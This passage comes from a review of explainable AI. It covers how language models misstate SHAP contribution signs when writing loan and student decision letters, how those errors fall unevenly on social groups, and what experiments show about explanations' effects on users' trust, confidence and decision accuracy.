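|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 → 99.3 → 99.7 | 90.5 → 96.0 → 96.0 | 8 | 3 |
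| GPT-5 | 96.3 → 99.7 → 100 | 88.5 → 95.7 → 96.8 | 10 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 96.0 → 98.0 → 98.0 | 91.2 → 97.0 → 97.8 | 7 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 95.2 → 98.5 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 95.5 → 98.0 | 5 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.0 → 97.0 → 99.0 | 84.7 → 91.2 → 93.0 | 12 | 23 |

Most of the gain came from the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could find the right answer in the table themselves, but the other three models did much better when the feedback included the answer. Allowing up to nine revisions made little difference except for Llama. Most of the texts still counted as faulty after that were correct, but the extractor had misread them.

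The improvement may be smaller in normal use. He and Martens generated four sets of original narratives and deliberately started from the worst. They also counted an unstated feature value as correct, so a writer could fix a wrong number by deleting it. In these runs each model checked its own revisions, so a text could score better by suiting that model's way of reading. When the five models voted on the errors instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better and left only one faulty text, so self-checking doesn't seem to explain its result.

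Adding a critic for style undid much of the progress. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of faulty texts fell from 30 to 20 after one revision, then rose to 28 after the second. One of the critic's suggestions was to move an unfavorable feature after all the favorable ones to improve the flow, which changed the apparent order of importance. The critic sometimes suggested reversing the direction of a feature's contribution to fit common sense.

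### Signs that contradict expectations

Some of the original errors had the same cause. For one student, having no family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the language model wrote that it lowered that chance.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues deliberately provoked this kind of error by reversing all the signs and the order of the features in the table before giving it to a language model. A faithful text would have kept the reversed signs, but the four models changed 15% to 31% of the signs in their texts back to the original, depending on the model. With correct tables, the same models got at most about 4% of the signs wrong. In the data on students, they most often restored the sign for past failed classes, apparently because the reversed sign implied that failing had improved a student's chances.

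Here the models recovered the right answer because it happened to match their prior assumptions. With a real table, relying on those assumptions causes errors whenever the model being explained has learned something unexpected.

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often this happens in explanations of unfavorable decisions. They trained classifiers on four datasets and drew 100 people with unfavorable predictions from each. The consequence was a refused loan (German Credit) or, hypothetically, a refused promotion (employees in Saudi Arabia), compulsory remedial classes (students in Portugal) or a rejected law school application (United States). Five language models explained each decision using the three largest SHAP values, the person's data and figures for people with favorable predictions. The prompt included the meaning of positive and negative SHAP values.

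| Model | Loans | Promotions | Students | Law school | All signs | All ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.0% | 99.3% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 92.7% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 81.0% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 97.3% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| ministral-14b | 67.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 92.8% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 60.5% | 64.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

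The first five columns give sign accuracy. The two small models, at the bottom, got roughly one sign in four wrong, although all the models gave at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset. Copying a feature's value is evidently easier for the models than giving the correct sign when it is unexpected.

In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a favorable feature as a reason for the unfavorable decision. The small models made this error on more than half of all favorable features, and claude-sonnet-4-6 made it on 3%. Loans had the lowest average accuracy because several values that lowered the predicted risk sound bad, such as having no checking account or a "critical" credit history. gpt-4o-mini never described these values correctly.

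A second cause of some errors was that, for a third of the students, all three of the largest contributions favored passing. These students could still be assigned remedial classes because the cutoff was a predicted risk of only 10%. With nothing in the list to support the decision, two of the models generated unfounded reasons, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". A lender with a strict cutoff could have the same problem, and its letter should then explain the cutoff instead of citing faults in the applicant.

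### How the errors affect social groups differently

None of the classifiers in the study used sex, age or the other protected attributes. The small models' explanations were still less accurate for some groups, because the values that triggered errors were more common in those groups.

The clearest example concerns promotions. Having one to five years of work experience was favorable in every case where it was among the largest contributions, but the text from gpt-4o-mini described it as unfavorable in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience shows commitment. This level of experience was more common among women (53%) than men (26%). As a result, the sign of the most important feature was correct for only 37% of the women but 70% of the men. The difference between younger and older employees was similar.

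Van den Bulck and colleagues changed only the age in the prompt to test whether the model was reacting to the age group itself. When they presented employees aged 21 to 30 as older, accuracy on the sign of the most important feature fell only from 34% to 32%. Work experience caused the errors, so leaving age or sex out of the prompt wouldn't prevent them. Leaving out the protected attributes even made gpt-4o-mini invent more feature values for women and young employees.

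The researchers found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness between groups or between versions of the prompt, none of them involving claude-sonnet-4-6 or gpt-4.1. However, explanations with accurate signs can still differ in quality, which an audit of signs alone would miss. When the prompt included race, claude-sonnet-4-6 added a statement that gender and race had played no role to 38% of the letters to non-white law applicants and 12% of those to white applicants. The statement is true, but it takes up space in a letter of at most 250 words. These letters to non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28% when the prompt left race out.

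The study used one English prompt and 100 people per dataset, so it could have missed smaller differences. gpt-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and newer small models may do better.

### One letter from a very small model

Pratama and Tseng audited one explanation from their credit-risk system, which used phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system estimated a 94% risk of default, mostly because of the size of the loan.

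The explanation omitted the size of the loan and attributed the predicted risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership and business plans. Only the direction for home ownership was right, since renting had raised the predicted risk and the other three features had lowered it. Sign accuracy was therefore 25%. Age wasn't among the four features the prompt listed as reasons, so the direction the model gave for it had no basis in the prompt.

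Pratama and Tseng suggest that the model gave its prior assumptions about credit more weight than the data. That could explain the business venture, which sounds risky, but not the income, because most people would expect $92,000 a year to lower the risk. The model may have listed whatever it could to support a high risk, as the small models did for the students.

Pratama and Tseng conclude that a restrictive prompt isn't enough. Their prompt limited the information supplied to the model and marked each listed feature as increasing or decreasing the risk, but the published template includes no instruction to keep to those directions. In Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' tests, sign accuracy was 96% to 99% with detailed instructions, compared with 77% to 92% for a short prompt with the same data. As Pratama and Tseng acknowledge, one case can't show how often such failures occur, and this one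 involved a very small model.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to use a stronger model. Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that lenders with less money will send worse explanations, since claude-sonnet-4-6 cost 25 times as much per word of output as gpt-4o-mini. But at the prices they list, a 250-word letter from the more expensive model costs less than one cent, even with a 2,000-word prompt. Privacy is a better reason to choose a small model, because a lender can run one on its own computers without sending applicants' data to another company. A stronger model alone isn't enough for a large lender, because at 98.6% accuracy, 10,000 letters with three features each would still contain about 420 wrong signs.

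A template prevents these errors because a program inserts the directions and numbers straight from the table. The template can be wrong, for example if a developer misunderstands what a positive contribution means, but the error will then appear in every letter and a few tests will reveal it. The lender could let a language model write only the transitions and background around these fixed sentences. That would keep some of the fluency, although the model could still add a sentence that contradicts them.

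For this reason, a lender that uses a language model at all should check the finished text. Pratama and Tseng propose checking that the prompt supplied every feature the text names, that every direction matches, and that the text mentions the largest contribution. Their explanation would have failed all three checks. In practice, the lender needs an extractor to check directions and has to accept its errors, although Pratama and Tseng say the checks need no further model. The phrase "due to their age, income, and home ownership status", for example, contains no word such as "raised" for a program to look up.

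False alarms do little harm if the lender sends texts that fail the check back for revision and uses a plain template after two attempts. Missed errors are more serious, especially in a US refusal notice, where a reversed sign can turn a factor that helped the applicant into an official reason for the refusal. For such notices, using only the template seems better.

A lender can also print the bar chart beside the text. The program draws the chart from the table, so a language model can't reverse its bars, and the applicant could see that credit history lowered her risk even if the text claimed the opposite. None of these studies tested whether readers notice such contradictions. They may not, since participants in the chart experiments often got questions about signs wrong. Readers also can't use the chart to detect an invented reason. An applicant who notices a contradiction needs to know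 which version to believe, so the letter should explain that the chart comes directly from the calculation.

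## Effects on users' confidence, trust and decisions

A chart or letter can be faithful in both senses and still not help the person who reads it. Studies of whether explanations help people often merge four different outcomes:

- *Predicting the model*: whether readers can tell what the model will output for another case.
- *Confidence*: how sure readers are of their own interpretation.
- *Trust*: whether readers believe that the model is accurate and are willing to rely on it.
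- *Decision quality*: how often readers' final decisions are right.

An explanation can improve one of users' confidence, trust and decisions while worsening another. For example, a loan officer who trusts a model more will make worse decisions if the extra trust leads her to accept its mistakes.

### Predicting what the model will do

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared SHAP and LIME in a study of 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science. The model sorted Boston homes into three price classes using five features. The researchers labeled the features F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about features such as crime. Each participant saw charts from only one method, studied its explanations for three homes, and then said what the model would predict for two others.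 The model had misclassified both, so guessing the true price didn't help.

At first, 34% of the SHAP users' predictions and 42% of the LIME users' predictions were right. Random guessing among three classes would be right 33% of the time. Participants then studied explanations of cases near the boundary between two classes, including some that the model had misclassified, and answered the same questions again. The share of correct predictions rose to 52% for SHAP users and 65% for LIME users.

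The two methods' overall scores, which combined four questions, didn't differ significantly at first, but LIME scored higher after the extra examples (p = 0.029). This is weak evidence for LIME, because the shares of correct predictions still didn't differ significantly. Some of the improvement may also come from practice, because everyone answered questions about the same two homes twice. The experiment can't show that either method helps, because it didn't include a group that saw no explanations.

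Eight SHAP users complained that the charts' changing scales had misled them, because a chart had long bars even when all its contributions were small. A lender can avoid this by using the same scale for every applicant.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, cite an experiment from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2014 paper in which explanations made people significantly better at predicting a model's output. But *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, with some explanation formats improving people's predictions and others showing no benefit or a negative association.

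### Confidence in one's own reading

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* measured how sure people were of their answers about four kinds of explanation. The 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, judged two statements about each explanation, one that it gave enough information to judge and one that it didn't. For example, one chart showed how important each feature was to a disease-risk model overall, but not how a feature affected one patient's result.

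For this chart, 68% of participants judged the first statement correctly. Far fewer recognized that the chart didn't give enough information to judge the second. Accuracy on such statements was only 39% even with the best of the four kinds of explanation. Participants who wrongly drew a conclusion from the chart were more confident than those who recognized its limits.

That chart showed general importance without signs, and people wrongly applied it to a single patient. Readers of signed contributions can make the opposite mistake. Chromik and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that people drew conclusions about a whole model from additive explanations of single predictions. A loan applicant who reads that her income added 15 points may feel just as sure that the model adds 15 points for everyone with that income.

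Technical training doesn't prevent misplaced confidence. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 of their participants which of two tasks was harder. Fifteen chose the first, but none of those 15 had answered the second correctly. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of mostly non-experts, found a correlation of only 0.33 between how well people thought they understood a loan model and how well they actually understood it.

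### Trust in a biased model

Kaufman and colleagues mainly studied how understanding affects trust. Their 818 participants saw explanations of a model that recommended whether to grant loans. In a test set, the original model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six displays, always for the same seven loan scenarios. Four of the displays show contributions: LIME's bar chart, SHAP's waterfall and force plots, and a colored table from a tool called ELI5. Ceteris-paribus profiles are graphs of how the output changes as one feature changes. Anchors are if-then rules, similar to sufficient sets. The average scores were:

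| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, but the correlation was only −0.28, so comprehension accounts for about 8% of the variation in trust. The quiz also gave the first four displays an advantage, because it tested the direction and size of each feature's effect, which the other two displays don't state.

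Perceived bias seems to explain the pattern. Each additional point of comprehension was associated with a 0.27-point increase in perceived bias, and each additional point of perceived bias with a 2.35-point decrease in trust. When the analysis controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

Three controlled experiments then tested whether these relationships were causal. The effects below are in standard deviations:

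| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit contributions to ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complex display for the biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Participants reasonably trusted the model less when they saw explicit contributions, which made it easier to notice that the model treated men and women very differently. With an equally clear display, participants trusted a fairer model more, so clear explanations don't reduce trust in every model. In the last experiment, people trusted the biased model more when a busier display made its bias less obvious. A lender that judged its explanations by how much trust they created would have chosen that display.

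The trust score combines belief in the model's accuracy with willingness to rely on it, and these can differ. The biased model was slightly more accurate than the fairer one (81% against 79%), so a well-informed person could consider it accurate and still refuse to let it decide about loans. Trust also depended heavily on the result, much more than on any change to the display. It was 1.26 standard deviations higher when participants expected to get a loan themselves or agreed that the model should refuse them one.

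Studies of professionals often measure trust without checking whether it is warranted. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP values increased their trust, but the survey didn't measure any decisions. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many cardiovascular professionals said that SHAP charts matched their clinical experience, and one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Agreement with clinical experience shows only that the contributions are plausible.

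### Decision quality

Weerts and colleagues ran an early test of whether SHAP helps people make better decisions. Participants judged whether alerts, which are cases flagged by a model, were correct or false alarms. In the first experiment, 102 students judged each of ten alerts first without SHAP values and then with them. They were right 59% of the time without the values and 61% with them, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of 5 percentage points or more. A second experiment, with 57 participants, also found no significant effect, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

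The SHAP values affected how people reasoned. For one case, participants mentioned the student's number of absences in 2 of 20 written justifications when they saw no SHAP values and in 11 of 29 when they saw them. Drawing attention to a feature can help or harm, depending on whether it is relevant to the case.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 analysts, some of them professional fraud reviewers, complete 3,735 case reviews with or without a bar chart of Shapley values and written reasons. The conditional version of the Shapley value multiplied the odds of higher confidence by 1.58 and the odds of a correct decision by 0.99. A version that used average feature values as its single reference multiplied them by 1.49 and 1.05. None of the eight versions tested reliably improved decisions, but moderate effects are still possible, since the 95% interval for the conditional version's effect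 on the odds of a correct decision runs from about 0.7 to 1.4.

The researchers see a severe risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. Their results are consistent with this, but analysts can become more confident without changing their decisions. The experiment also can't show whether the chart or the written reasons raised the analysts' confidence, because they saw both together.

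*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) separates the effect of SHAP from that of adding a clinical explanation. Clinicians saw a result alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and a clinical explanation, and acceptance was highest with the clinical explanation. Higher acceptance improves decisions only if the advice is right. As with NEURON's narratives, the difference may have come from the added medical knowledge rather than the format.

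### Catching errors or accepting more

Even a rise in overall accuracy doesn't show that people are better at catching errors. Suppose loan officers review 100 predictions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| What the officers see | Right predictions they accept | Wrong predictions they reject | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 |
| An explanation that raises acceptance | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 |
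| An explanation that exposes errors | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 76 |

Both explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 72 to 76, but the first halves the number of model errors the officers catch. This difference becomes important if the model gets worse. If half of its predictions were wrong, and the officers accepted correct predictions and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as before, they would make 60 correct decisions without an explanation, 55 with the first and 70 with the second.

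Signed contributions could help users spot errors. A loan officer might notice that a long, clean credit history had raised the risk by 12 points, or that the income printed beside a bar was wrong. Similarly, students in a study by Weerts and colleagues said they treated intuitive SHAP values as support for a prediction and gave the model's confidence score less weight when the values seemed odd. But checking predictions this way works only if the error shows in the contributions and the user's intuition is right. If an applicant has just lost her job and the model has no information about it, the contributions will look normal and may make the wrong prediction more convincing.

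The best evidence for a benefit comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16% (95% interval 0% to 33%). The share of correct decisions rose by 2 to 4 percentage points. There was no measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice, though a small drop could have gone unnoticed.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely more on predictions without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. People who saw only the prediction already followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. If explanations had made people follow only more correct predictions, accuracy should have risen, so people probably also followed more wrong ones. Persuasive explanations also reduced the number of people who outperformed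 the model. The paper cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the prediction alone does.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes how a faithful text explanation could make an error harder to notice. The researchers gave a consumption forecasting model misleading past values, recalculated the SHAP values, and generated texts that described them faithfully. A judge recognized 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when shown only the features and SHAP values, but 15% when also shown the text. The judge was apparently a language model, so the result may not apply to people.

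There is more evidence that explanations increase confidence or acceptance than that they help people catch errors. This conclusion is less certain for signed contributions than for explanations in general, because several of these experiments tested written explanations rather than charts of contributions.

An experiment that could tell the two effects apart would need:

1. Separate groups that see the prediction alone, the prediction with contributions, and the prediction with contributions and text.
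2. A first decision from each participant before seeing the prediction, to distinguish following the model from already agreeing with it.
3. Wrong predictions with known correct answers, including some errors that show in the contributions and some that don't.
4. Another group that sees contributions from a different case. If acceptance rises just as much in this group, the content of the explanation isn't the cause.
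5. Separate results for right and wrong predictions.

Some studies already include parts of this design. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, gave 19 intensive-care physicians both safe and unsafe recommendations with explanations. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had sonographers work first without AI, then with predictions, and then with both predictions and explanations.

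Such experiments also need to be large enough to detect an effect. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 evaluations in medicine, which typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors caught, researchers need about 95 independent judgments of wrong predictions in each group. For a rise from 40% to 50%, they need almost 400. Including more wrong predictions makes these numbers easier to reach, but participants may then learn to distrust the model more than they would at work.

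A lender could run a smaller test with its own loan officers, using past applications that the model got wrong. It would have to choose from applications it approved, since nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. The test would therefore mostly show whether officers notice when the model underestimates a risk, not when it overestimates one.
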